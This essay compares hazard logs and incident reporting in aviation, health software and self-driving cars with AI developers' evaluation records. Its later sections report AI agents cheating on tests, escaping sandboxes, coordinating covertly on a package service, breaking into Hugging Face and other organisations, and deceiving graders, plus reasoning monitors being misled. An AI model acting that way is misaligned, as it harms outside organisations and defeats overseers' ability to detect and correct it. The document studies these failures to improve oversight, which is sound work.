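### The Nimrod's unfinished log

On 2 September 2006 an RAF Nimrod, a maritime patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, a lawyer, led the official inquiry and wrote its report, *The Nimrod Review* (2009). He later recounted in *Zen and Safety Cases* (2017) that fuel had leaked onto hot pipes in a part of the lower fuselage that the crew could not reach and had no automatic fire suppression.

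The Nimrod already had a safety case, a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. BAE Systems drew it up with the Ministry of Defence's project team, and the technology company QinetiQ acted as independent adviser. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review* quotes Haddon-Cave calling the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish".

BAE Systems had left 40 percent of the hazards "Open" and 30 percent "Unclassified", according to the executive summary, which Parallel Project Training reprints in *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. The hazard that mattered, H73, was a catastrophic fire around the hot pipes. Nobody had assessed it properly, and it was both open and unclassified. Because the two groups overlap, between 40 and 70 percent of the hazards were open, unclassified or both.

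A reader who picked five hazards at random would have had about a 92 percent chance of finding at least one still open. But at handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave the Ministry's team and QinetiQ the misleading impression that the work was complete and ready for signature. QinetiQ was a separate company and could have objected, but its independence didn't help because, according to *The Nimrod Review*, it indicated that it was satisfied without having read BAE's reports.

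Haddon-Cave also found a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years, which turned the safety case into a paperwork exercise. Long service is some evidence of safety, but weak evidence about fuel leaks, which may become more common as an aircraft ages.

The inquiry wrote its severe criticism knowing that 14 people had died, so hindsight may have affected it. The percentages are less open to hindsight because they describe the state of the work two years before the fire. The duty to look for hazards had achieved something, since H73 was on the list. The process failed at the later steps, when someone had to classify the hazard, decide what to do about it and check the decision. A rule against accepting a safety case with unclassified catastrophic hazards would have stopped the handover, unless a hurried team had marked each one "Improbable" without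 assessing it.

### Two logs for one hospital program

In England, the standard DCB0129 requires the maker of health software to keep a hazard log, and DCB0160 requires the hospital or other organisation that installs it to keep one too. The maker and the installing organisation can each see hazards that the other can't.

Suppose the maker of a prescribing program records in its hazard log that a nurse with two patients' files open might give a drug to the wrong patient. To prevent this, the maker relies on a large banner showing the patient's name. A hospital then installs the program on small tablets, where the banner disappears as soon as the nurse scrolls down. Only the hospital is likely to notice this, but it needs the maker to redesign the screen, so the maker's and the hospital's logs are useful mainly if someone compares them.

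A survey of whether hospitals held these documents would measure one kind of compliance. The Nimrod programme would have done well on it, because it had a safety case, a numbered list of hazards and a named independent adviser. In a better audit, auditors would also pick a few hazards from each log and ask to see evidence that the listed measures work on the ward.

### California's disengagement reports

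California has allowed companies to test self-driving cars with a driver on board since 2014 and without one since 2018. Companies with a testing permit had to file a yearly report on the miles they had driven in autonomous mode, how often someone had to disengage that mode, and why. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) gives the old definition of a disengagement as a deactivation of autonomous mode because the technology had failed or safety required the test driver to take over immediately.

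The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which collected the reports, describes the same rule more broadly. In the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026), disengagements include precautionary and routine interventions. If two public bodies can differ over what the word covered, companies could too. Two invented companies show how much this matters:

| | Company A | Company B |
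|---|---|---|
| Miles driven | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Takeovers that prevented a likely crash | 2 | 6 |
| Precautionary takeovers reported | 48 | 4 |
| Total disengagements reported | 50 | 10 |
| Miles per disengagement | 2,000 | 10,000 |

Company B looks five times better, although its cars came close to crashing three times as often. Company A may tell its drivers to intervene early, or it may report more of what they do. Knowing which takeovers had prevented a crash would still not be enough to rank the two with confidence, because if the companies were equally safe, a split at least as uneven as two and six would happen by chance about 29 percent of the time.

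Like the takeovers, the miles were not all comparable. A thousand miles on a quiet suburban road are easier than a thousand in central San Francisco, so a company could improve its disengagement rate by changing its route. Permit holders logged more than nine million test miles in the year to November 2025, nearly half of them without a driver. A disengagement meant something different in those cars because nobody sat ready to take over. Cars in commercial service under a deployment permit were exempt, so the figures could omit a company's most advanced operations.

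The reports were more useful for following one company over time, if it kept the same roads and the same instructions to drivers. The stated reasons could also matter more than the total. In October 2021, a Pony.ai test car hit a road divider and a traffic sign within 2.5 seconds of its driving system shutting down. Federal investigators found that the software could mistake a tiny rounding difference for an error in the car's location. A yearly total would count this shutdown the same as a driver taking over as a precaution.

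### What California counts now

The DMV ended disengagement reports in rules that it finalised on 28 April 2026. It had concluded that they offered no meaningful insight into safety. The industry had opposed expanding the reports and proposed the main replacement, but the weakness of the old figures was real whoever pointed it out. Companies must now report their miles along with these events:

| Event | What triggers a report |
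|---|---|
| System failure | A malfunction stops the system from driving reliably, and the test driver takes over |
| Hard braking, during testing only | The car loses at least 3 metres per second (about 7 mph), slowing by more than 5 m/s² for at least half a second, where the speed limit is 35 mph or more |
| Immobilisation | A driverless car stops in a traffic lane and cannot go on, so that someone has to retrieve it or drive it |

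The first of these still depends on a judgement. Suppose a test driver brakes because the car has not reacted to a cyclist, while the software reports no fault. One company may report a system failure, since the definition covers degraded performance, while another may call the takeover precautionary and report nothing. The old definition clearly included a takeover needed for safety. The new rule removes many trivial entries, but the company has to decide what an odd event means before the regulator hears of it, as Boeing's engineers did with the squawk about MCAS.

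A computer can apply the braking rule without human judgement. The rule also covers an important kind of event, because 58 percent of the self-driving car crashes reported to the DMV from 2018 to 2022 were rear-end collisions, according to a study that the California State Assembly cites. But because the threshold is fixed, hard braking on a 25 mph street outside a school doesn't count. The DMV also dropped a proposed requirement to describe what caused each braking event and how the company responded, because staff would have had to collect this information by hand. The DMV can still ask about a particular incident.

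Before the new rules, the DMV learned of immobilised cars only from social media and the news. San Francisco's transport authority warned in January 2023 that reported stops were probably a fraction of the total, because most reports came from late at night, when few people were around to notice. In December 2025 a power cut put out the city's traffic signals, and cars run by Waymo, the largest robotaxi company, stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo 31 times and once waited on hold for 53 minutes. Because the cars eventually completed their trips, many of these stops might not qualify as immobilisations, which require someone to retrieve or drive the car.

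California also requires a description of the company's safety case before it allows driverless testing. The DMV decided not to ask for all the supporting evidence, which may be long and highly technical. It also withdrew a plan to make companies submit changes to the safety case within ten business days, after they objected that it was unclear which changes were "material". The DMV can request an update, but it has to know that something has changed. The description can therefore go out of date, much as Boeing's hazard tables for MCAS did.

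The state has also changed its penalties. Previously it could only suspend or revoke a permit, and it rarely did. It can now restrict a company's fleet size, hours or area, or require a test driver in the car. This may encourage honest reports, because a company that admits a fault has less reason to fear losing its permit.

### The federal crash order

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, has required crash reports since 2021. IIHS (2026), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, calls its order the only national crash-reporting requirement for such vehicles. The current version is NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), in force since 16 June 2025. It covers automated driving systems, which do all the driving at least some of the time, and "Level 2" driver assistance, which steers and controls speed while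 a human must stay attentive:

| Most serious result of the crash | Automated driving | Level 2 assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment, an airbag deployment, or a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist struck | Within 5 days | Within 5 days |
| A vehicle towed away | Within 5 days | No report |
| Damage probably above $1,000 | Monthly | No report |
| Less damage, but the car hit something or was the only vehicle involved | Monthly | No report |
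| Less damage, after another vehicle hit the car | No report | No report |
| No contact | No report | No report |

NHTSA defined several terms to leave companies little room for interpretation. A crash counts if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it, so a company can't avoid reporting a crash because the software handed over control just before impact. A failed attempt to switch the system on also counts. A company must report what it hears from any source, including a lawsuit or a news story, even if it hasn't verified the claim. A report is therefore not an admission, which should reduce the fear of liability.

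However, a company has to report a crash only if it learns of it. If two makers each have 100 reportable crashes, one whose cars transmit data after every impact might file 90 reports, while one that relies on complaints from owners might file 20 because it hears of fewer crashes. NHTSA warns about this difference on its page of published data, *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, and adds that companies need not reveal how many vehicles they have or how far these travel.

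The crash reports don't include the mileage needed to calculate a crash rate, and mileage from other sources rarely covers the same driving. The California State Assembly counted 927 crashes reported to NHTSA in 12 months. Dividing that count by California's nine million test miles would not give a meaningful rate, because the crashes happened in several states and include commercial trips, which the test miles leave out. Severity is more informative. Of the 218 crashes with injuries since 2021, seven caused serious injuries, and companies reported two deaths.

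The 2025 amendment removed some reports and duplicate paperwork. NHTSA's chief counsel, Peter Simshauser, said it would let manufacturers develop faster and spend less time on unnecessary process, according to FleetOwner's *NHTSA loosens autonomous vehicle regulations* (2025). Consumer Reports welcomed the decision to keep the order but objected, in *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program*, that it did not meaningfully address underreporting. Comparisons of crash totals from before and after June 2025 have to allow for the rule change.

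In May 2026 NHTSA decided to keep the order as it was, and explained why in *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026). The agency refused requests to collect near misses, total mileage and independently verified data. It sees the order as an early warning of defects rather than a way to compare companies, and believes its investigators can ask for mileage when they need it. The order lasts until April 2028, and NHTSA plans to make it a permanent regulation.

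Cost was one of NHTSA's main objections to collecting more data. The agency estimates that each report takes two hours and that all the companies together spend 19,208 hours a year on them, the work of about ten full-time employees. That total may be too high, because it assumes about 5,400 crashes a year with automated driving systems, nearly six times the number that the Assembly counted. Near misses would be far more numerous than crashes, so the agency's concern about volume is reasonable. But it could limit the number of reports by using a measurable trigger, like California's braking threshold, or by asking for a random sample.

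### What Cruise left out

On 2 October 2023 a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The car ran over her and stopped. It then failed to detect that she was underneath and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet, according to the prosecutors' account in Local News Matters (2024).

The order at that time required a report within one day and another within ten. Cruise filed both without mentioning the dragging, though NHTSA asserts in its *Consent Order* that the company already knew about it. According to Products Liability Law Reporter, Cruise disclosed the dragging in an updated report the following month. The company later agreed to a civil penalty of $1.5 million. It also reviewed its earlier reports and added missing details to four of them, all about low-speed crashes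 without severe injuries.

In November 2024 Cruise admitted to submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation (U.S. Attorney's Office, *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*). It agreed to a $500,000 fine in a deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors hold back a charge while the company keeps to certain terms. The agreement lasts three years, according to Claims Journal (2024).

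Cruise's first reports were on time and described a real crash, so a check for late or missing forms would have found nothing wrong. But the reports left out what the car did after the first impact, which was the strongest evidence of a fault in its software. Because a human driver had caused the initial collision, a reader of the incomplete reports could have seen Cruise's car as little more than an unlucky participant.

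The case also shows the value of mandatory reporting. Because Cruise had to describe the crash, NHTSA could compare the company's account with the facts, and prosecutors could charge it over a false record. If reporting had been voluntary, Cruise could have kept quiet. The fines were small compared with the other consequences. California took away Cruise's permit after claims that the company had misrepresented the crash by pausing a video before the dragging. Cruise never regained permission to run cars without a driver, and General Motors stopped funding the service.

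NHTSA could check a sample of reports after companies file them, as the back-checkers did in Gujarat. The agency argues that independent verification would delay reports while the evidence is fresh, which is a good reason not to verify them before filing but doesn't rule out later checks. If it demanded the video and data for a random 5 percent of reports, the chance of checking at least one falsified report would be 5 percent for a company that falsified one and about 40 percent for a company that falsified ten. Investigators could add the most serious crashes to the sample.

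Public scrutiny is harder to rely on. Companies may ask NHTSA to keep three fields confidential, including the narrative, where they describe what happened before, during and after a crash. A reader of the published data might therefore learn that a car hit a pedestrian but not that it then dragged her.

### Reports without punishment

Aviation also has a voluntary system, the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run for the FAA since 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can report mistakes and hazards to NASA, which removes their names before it shares the reports. The FAA does not use these reports to punish people, except in cases of accidents or crimes. Someone who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty even if the FAA learns of it some other way.

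People have a reason to tell NASA about near misses that left no wreckage and nobody else noticed. An order to report crashes can't easily compel these reports, because a regulator must know that an event happened before it can punish anyone for hiding it. But people choose what to send NASA. A hundred reports about one airport may mean that it is dangerous or that its pilots are conscientious, so the totals can't be used as accident rates.

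Reports would also be hard to keep confidential in a test programme. Thousands of pilots fly the same type of airliner, but if only one prototype flew on Tuesday, every colleague would know who had reported its odd roll. The body receiving the report would have to withhold identifying details from the company while still telling it enough to find the fault. A scheme like NASA's would not have protected anyone who reported the Cruise crash, because that was an accident, but it could have covered a near miss during an earlier test.

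### The case for and against compulsion

The best argument for mandatory reporting is that it lets outsiders demand reports and check them. NHTSA says reports on Level 2 systems have informed numerous investigations. The agency is judging its own programme, but its claim is plausible because it had few timely sources of information about these crashes before 2021. Voluntary reports cannot replace mandatory ones, since a company in trouble can stop sending them.

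Critics of mandatory forms can cite the Nimrod as proof that people will complete a form without thinking about the hazard. This is a stronger argument against relying on the form than against requiring it, because staff who already believed the aircraft was safe would probably not have looked harder for hazards if the search had been optional. But requiring the form does harm if managers then treat the finished document as a reason to stop looking, as the Ministry's team seems to have done after 2004.

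Narrow readings of definitions are easier to prevent. NHTSA's rule on unverified claims and California's braking threshold both take away the company's choice about whether an event counts, at the point when it has the most to lose. Such rules work for events that someone can define in advance. They would not have caught the G650's unexplained rolls or a patient's strangely normal liver enzymes, so a programme would still need a way for testers to report anything they find odd.

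Fear of liability can affect both what people write and what they find out. Under the federal order, a carmaker with poor crash data has fewer crashes to report than a rival with better recorders. The penalties for an incomplete report, up to $27,874 a day for each violation, don't correct this, because they apply only to what a company knows. NHTSA could remove the advantage by also requiring carmakers to meet a minimum standard for recording and transmitting crash data.

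## AI developers' evaluation records and when they are judged

AI developers can save everything a model reads and writes during a test, so they seldom fail to report an incident for lack of data, as a carmaker may when its cars don't send it data about a crash. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each had records showing that its models had broken into other organisations' systems before any of its staff knew about the break-ins.

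### What a test run leaves behind

In a developer-run evaluation, the company that made an AI model also tests it. Many of these tests involve agents, models that work through a task in steps and use tools such as a web browser. A run produces a score, a transcript, a grader's decision and sometimes monitoring alerts. The transcript records the agent's instructions, written reasoning and actions, and what its tools returned, step by step. The grader, which may be a simple program or another AI model, compares the agent's answer with a marking scheme. Monitoring software raises an alert when it detects something unusual, such as unexpected network traffic.

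Most published results give only the score. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, argue that a score can't support the conclusions people draw from it. A coding agent that fails because of a small typing error gets the same zero as one that fails after deleting a whole branch of the code. The researchers describe three threats to validity, with examples that people found by reading transcripts:

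| Threat | What a reader of the score assumes | What transcripts have shown |
|---|---|---|
| Internal validity | The score reflects the model's ability | Some agents copied answers from the internet, while some graders counted refusals as failures |
| External validity | The ability carries over to real work | Software maintainers would have rejected about half the "passing" repairs in one test |
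| Safety | The agent reached its result acceptably | Some agents refunded or charged customers more than double the correct amount |

An agent can therefore pass while doing something dangerous, much as the invented battery pack passed while one cell overheated.

A transcript also has to be complete, including the agent's full instructions. Without them, a reader deciding whether the agent cheated cannot tell a forbidden shortcut from a clever one. The instructions can be hard to reconstruct because the test's designers, the model's maker and the software connecting the model to its tools may each supply a part.

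### Faults in half the airline tasks

Kirgis and colleagues demonstrated their method on τ-Bench Airline, a test with 50 customer-service tasks. The agent talks to a simulated customer, looks up bookings in a database and must follow the airline's written policy. The usual score is the share of tasks that an agent would complete five times out of five. This measure is demanding because an agent that succeeds in 80 percent of attempts at a task will succeed five times in a row only 33 percent of the time.

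The researchers found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks. In nine, the official answer conflicted with the airline's policy. Eight had ambiguous instructions, and another eight had errors in the database or the grading. Without the faulty tasks, the average score of 13 models rose from 20.8 to 40.0 percent.

A score of 20.8 percent on all 50 tasks equals 10.4 tasks passed, and 40 percent on the 25 left after removing the faulty ones equals 10, so the agents hardly ever passed the faulty tasks. But the researchers began their search with tasks that nearly every agent failed, so removing the tasks they judged faulty was likely to raise the average. Their case therefore depends on the specific fault they identified in each task. A team at Amazon had separately checked the same test and agreed with them on 41 of the 50 tasks, which is good support for their findings.

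In 13 of the sound tasks, the simulated customer pressed the agent to break the airline's rules. The transcripts showed that GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in as Gemini 2.5 Flash, although the two models had similar scores.

### What an incident record should hold

Investigating an AI incident takes more than the transcript. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, recommend that an incident report name the exact model and system versions, give settings such as the random seed, and describe the tools the agent could use. The developer should also keep complete, time-stamped records of each component's inputs and outputs, and a history of changes to the system. Investigators can then request sensitive material left out of the report, and may be able to reproduce the incident.

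How long the developer keeps these records also matters. Ezell and colleagues suggest that companies keep them for a standard period and extend it if an investigation becomes necessary. They note that Anthropic kept customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default. If Anthropic had deleted its test-run records that quickly, it would have lost the evidence of an intrusion in January 2026 that it found only in August.

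Their list deals mainly with the AI system. An engineering log would also record human decisions, which is particularly useful for events that have not yet caused harm. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, calls such an event an AI hazard if it "could plausibly lead to an AI incident", and Ezell and colleagues adopt this definition. Someone therefore has to judge whether an incident is plausible before any harm occurs.

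### Three time horizons for one model

A judgement about what counts as cheating can change a score enormously. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, tried to measure the 50 percent time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the length of task, in hours of a skilled person's work, that a model completes half the time. METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same set-up. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden material that gave the expected answer. The result depended on how METR scored these attempts:

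| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures, METR's usual rule | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Far beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

To see why the figures differ so much, suppose a model attempts ten tasks that would each take a person 16 hours. It solves four honestly, cheats on four and fails two. Its success rate is 40 percent if cheating counts as failure, 67 percent if the evaluator leaves out the tasks it cheated on, and 80 percent if cheating counts as success. The time horizon is the task length at which the success rate falls to 50 percent, so it is below 16 hours under the first rule and probably above 16 hours under the other two. Leaving out the cheating attempts also left METR with no data on several informative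 long tasks, which helps to explain why the upper end of that interval is nearly 900 times the lower.

METR published all three figures and called none of them robust. It concluded from other test results and the general trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

Counting cheating as failure makes sense for measuring whether a model can do the work. But an attempt to cheat is also a safety observation, and this rule groups it with ordinary failures. Each attempt needs its own entry, regardless of how the test is scored. About two weeks after METR's post, agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol took part in a break-in at another company while trying to cheat on a test.

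METR found the model's open misbehaviour partly reassuring. OpenAI had detected it and told METR, so METR thought the company would probably also notice more worrying tendencies. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR might become more concerned, because the model could have learned to avoid detection. The argument is sensible, but it depends on which model runs a company monitors. OpenAI later said it had monitored models' reasoning mainly in agents its staff used for coding, rather than in research and test runs.

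### What OpenAI's staff saw before the break-in

The break-in began during ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and use security flaws. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that limit such work in its released products, because it wanted to measure the models' full ability. The agents worked in a sandbox, an isolated environment that was supposed to keep them off the internet. They could fetch software packages from an internal service, however, and during training runs in May some agents began leaving one another messages there. The technical report that OpenAI published in August 2026 gives the dates on which its staff noticed something:

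| Date | What staff could see | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An agent using the message board, and forbidden internet access | OpenAI's chronology gives no decision |
| 27 June | Agents from an ExploitGym run scanning the internal network | On-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | The package service had failed the night before, and agents had administrator's control of it | Took it offline, rebuilt it and blocked the known flaw |
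| 7 July | A rebuilt service | Resumed the cybersecurity tests |
| 17 July | An announcement by Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, of a break-in | Asked, as a customer, whether OpenAI's own data was affected |
| 20 July | Hugging Face passwords and keys among files the agents had stored | Contacted Hugging Face and established the link |

The agents had reached the internet again just after midnight UTC on 8 July. They broke into parts of Hugging Face's working systems between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI made the connection a week after the break-in ended and 55 days after the first entry in the table.

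The advice of 27 June is easier to understand if we set aside what happened later. Agents in a hacking test are supposed to probe computers, so a network scan could look like normal progress, just as a rise in liver enzymes looked like a sign of recovery in the fialuridine trials. But the responders had also found that the agents were using the package service to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network, and the nature of the test didn't explain why they could scan outside their sandbox.

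OpenAI dealt with the flaw it found on 5 July quickly and well by the usual standards for a software fault. It removed the shared password that the agents had misused, restricted what they could request and reported the flaw to the service's maker. But according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not then know about the message board or appreciate its significance. Responders had identified the board eight days earlier, and another team had seen it in May.

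Rebuilding the service also left the agents unchanged. The agents that started a new message board on 8 July had gone through training while the first board existed. On 6 July, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service failed, but another succeeded about 35 hours later. Failed attempts are less reassuring here than clean runs of a battery, because an agent can keep changing its approach until something works.

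The test itself contained an earlier warning. ExploitGym had said that some of its tasks might be impossible, and in OpenAI's own runs no model had ever solved 198 of the 898. In a table of scores, these are ordinary failures, but they made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as any other. OpenAI considers these tasks a significant reason why agents began to probe their sandbox.

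OpenAI accepts, with hindsight, that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response". The restart on 7 July is the easiest decision in the table to criticise on the evidence available at the time. Staff had proof that agents had taken control of a system outside their sandbox, and waiting a few days to test the new arrangement would have done little harm. They had repaired the fault they knew about, as Boeing's engineers did after the June 2016 squawk, but had not established whether the wider danger remained.

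Less has been published about these decisions than about the attack. Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI left out the instructions it had given the agents. OpenAI also asked METR and Redwood Research, a safety research group, to examine only 7 to 13 July, which excludes the decisions of 27 June and 5 July. OpenAI says it is still reviewing how it responds to such incidents.

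### Anthropic's second look

OpenAI disclosed the incident on 21 July, and Anthropic began reviewing its own tests two days later. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs in which a model could have reached the internet. By 24 July the company had found three incidents, the earliest from April. In six runs, models had gained access to the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic had contacted two of the organisations by 30 July, and neither had noticed the access.

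The test instructions told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside company that built the tests. In the most serious case, a model obtained several hundred rows of data from a real company with the same name as a fictional target.

The first search did not find everything. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, Anthropic came across a set that it had left out by mistake, including a fourth incident from January. It published this in an assessment that Infosecurity Magazine dates to 9 September. The three discoveries compare as follows:

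| Case | Already on record | What prompted the second look | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face | Two earlier alerts, and the agents' transcripts | A new alert on 19 July | 7 days after the break-in ended |
| Anthropic's first three incidents | Full transcripts | OpenAI's disclosure | Up to about 3 months |
| Anthropic's fourth incident | Full transcripts | Collecting records for METR | About 7 months |

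Anthropic needed a day to find the first three, so most of the delay came before anyone started looking. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the company monitored some high-risk tests live, but generally ran automated checks on only a sample of transcripts afterwards. A random 5 percent sample, for example, would have had about a 26 percent chance of including any of the six bad runs.

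Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July, it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, because the models' written reasoning repeatedly described the real internet as part of the simulation. By September, Anthropic thought the models had tended to explain away evidence that their targets were real, and had pursued the task recklessly. It admitted that it should not have based such strong claims only on what the models wrote.

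The company reached this view partly through experiments in which researchers restarted a model from a chosen point in the transcript, changed the evidence it saw and watched what it did. In the case they found most worrying, a model called Claude Mythos 5 had published a harmful software package, which 15 real systems installed. Stronger evidence that the internet was real did not meaningfully change the model's behaviour until that evidence became unambiguous.

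Another model had stopped its attack after concluding that the target was real. In July Anthropic listed this among its grounds for "cautious optimism". When researchers restarted the model from different points in that run, it usually continued the attack, and Anthropic now says the good ending may have been luck. The company had at first treated a near miss as evidence of safety, as people did in Dillon and Tinsley's experiments. AI developers have good reason to keep the exact model as well as the transcript, because they can then replay a run many times and estimate how often it ends badly. Boeing could not replay a test flight from the moment a pilot met a problem.

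### Too many transcripts for people to read

Anthropic's later search covered about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million of them, which an AI model then reviewed. At five minutes each, a person would have needed more than 400 years to review them. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious.

Automated readers make the task possible, but they make many mistakes. Kirgis and colleagues asked two AI models to find the faulty airline tasks and compared their answers, and those of Amazon's team, with their own manual check:

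| Checker | Faulty tasks found, out of 25 | Sound tasks wrongly flagged, out of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon's team | 20 | 4 |
| GPT-5 | 23 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 24 | 9 |

The AI models missed fewer faults than the human team but raised more false alarms. These rates may not apply to the search for break-ins, which is a different task and used newer tools. False alarms matter more when the event is rare. A reader that caught every break-in and wrongly flagged 1 percent of other runs would produce about 1,400 false alarms among Anthropic's 141,006 runs, along with six real cases.

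People who check hundreds of false alarms may start to dismiss real ones. Anthropic found a similar problem when it reviewed the tasks it uses to train its models. Its monitors had flagged faulty tasks, including some that rewarded cheating, but in some cases human reviewers dismissed the warnings as false positives, and the tasks stayed in use longer than they should have. The company does not say why the reviewers dismissed them, but workload may have contributed, because it had been producing new tasks faster than its systems could check them.

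Reviewers can also be misled by the records they read. When Anthropic tested its newer monitors on the old incidents, those that examine a model's reasoning after the event would have missed the Mythos 5 case because they accepted the model's arguments that nothing real was at risk. An engineer's confident but mistaken explanation in a problem report can mislead a reviewer in the same way. Anthropic's separate monitors for blocking dangerous actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour in these tests.

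OpenAI is more confident about monitoring reasoning. It says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. This is plausible, because its agents wrote very explicitly in their reasoning about trying to deceive the grader. But OpenAI checked the system against an incident it already understood. A fairer test would use incidents that the monitor's designers did not know about.

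Early judgement can work when someone notices a pattern and acting on it means losing little work. In February Anthropic's staff saw a model writing notes to an imaginary reviewer during training, a sign that it was learning to please whoever graded its work. They discarded three days of training and restarted from an earlier version.

### No agreed scale of severity

AI developers have no common scale for the severity of what happens during their tests. Aviation engineers may disagree about whether a fault is Major or Hazardous, but they share definitions of both terms. Anthropic rated its models' behaviour in three of the incidents from green to red and described the ratings as subjective. After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI was still developing a framework to define which behaviours staff must escalate and how they should respond.

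A developer using a scale would also have to decide whether to rate what happened or what could have happened. The network scan of 27 June did no known harm, but its worst credible result was a break-in at another company, since the agents were skilled at hacking, had no product safeguards and were already outside their sandbox. American military engineers would rate the worst credible result. A developer that rated the actual result would put most warnings in the lowest class until one caused damage.

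OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity if they can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that an alert in the most severe group is false. This rule would probably have stopped the run on 27 June, because the scan was real. But it applies only once someone has put the alert in that group, and staff could have classed a scan during a hacking test as routine. Stopping every run with an odd scan would be expensive and would hinder tests that companies need for designing safeguards.

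### Is there a hazard log?

The incident reports from OpenAI and Anthropic describe transcripts, alerts, investigations and new safeguards, but not a hazard log in the engineering sense, though either company may keep one privately. On 5 July OpenAI's responders opened a security incident, which is closer to a problem report than a hazard log because it concerned one compromised service.

Suppose OpenAI had kept a log with fields like those the American military requires. By 7 July its staff already knew enough to write most of this entry:

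| Field | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | Agents in hacking tests reach systems outside their sandbox |
| Possible mishap | A break-in at another company |
| Evidence so far | Internet access in May; network scan on 27 June; control of the package service found on 5 July |
| Measures | Rebuild the service; remove the shared password; block the known flaw |
| Verification | Needed: a supervised attempt by the same agents to get out |
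| Status | Open |
| Risk acceptance | Name of the person who approves the restart |

The evidence row would have mattered most, because it brings together three observations that different people had made over six weeks. Anyone approving the restart would also have had to notice the missing verification. As with any log, staff might still have left out an observation or accepted the risk without reading the entry properly.

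OpenAI plans to cover part of this by specifying which teams must take part in a response and who may pause or restart an activity. Anthropic now asks outside testers to have the model try to escape from a sandbox under close supervision before a test begins, and to confirm that each task has a solution. Both checks would supply evidence for the verification field.

A log would also help a developer answer questions from outside. In a letter of 2 September to Anthropic's chief executive, Casar (2026), a member of the US House of Representatives, complained that the company had not released the logs he had requested or said how many times in the past year a model used inside the company had acted outside its authorised environment. A week later Anthropic released the Mythos 5 transcript and the results of its wider search, but that search was for cases as serious as the ones it already knew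 about. The company had separately reported, without giving a number, that models had used wrongly configured sandboxes without compromising anything beyond them. To count those near misses, someone at Anthropic would have had to recognise and classify each one.

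## Outside checks on AI evaluations and the rules on incident records

Most of what the public knows about these incidents comes from the companies whose models were involved, and outsiders usually need an invitation to examine a developer's test records. OpenAI invited outsiders in after its agents broke into Hugging Face. The investigation that followed examined the attack in more detail than the company's own account did, but covered much less of what happened before and afterwards.

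### Six days at OpenAI

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI's offices in July and August. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, was under contract to METR. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning, and a copy of the main message board with more than 70,000 messages and files. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. METR took no fee, but the team used about $400,000 in free computing credits.

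The original plan was for two days. At first the team had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. Such a selection can show how agents attacked, but not how many did not take part. After the team pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back and eventually supplied nearly 1,200 transcripts, selected by a simple search for any agent that had used the message board.

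The message board was a second record of the same events, so the team could use it to check whether this larger set was complete. They picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. They concluded that their set included the agents behind well over 95 percent of the relevant activity. Even if they had traced all 100 messages, up to about 3 percent of the activity could still be missing, by the rule of three.

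The outsiders added to OpenAI's account that about 1,200 agents used the message board between 8 and 13 July, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the grader worked, although many news reports had described the attack as an attempt to steal the test answers. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents could already produce acceptable answers but wrongly believed that the grader would read their transcripts and reject any answer they had not obtained in the prescribed way.

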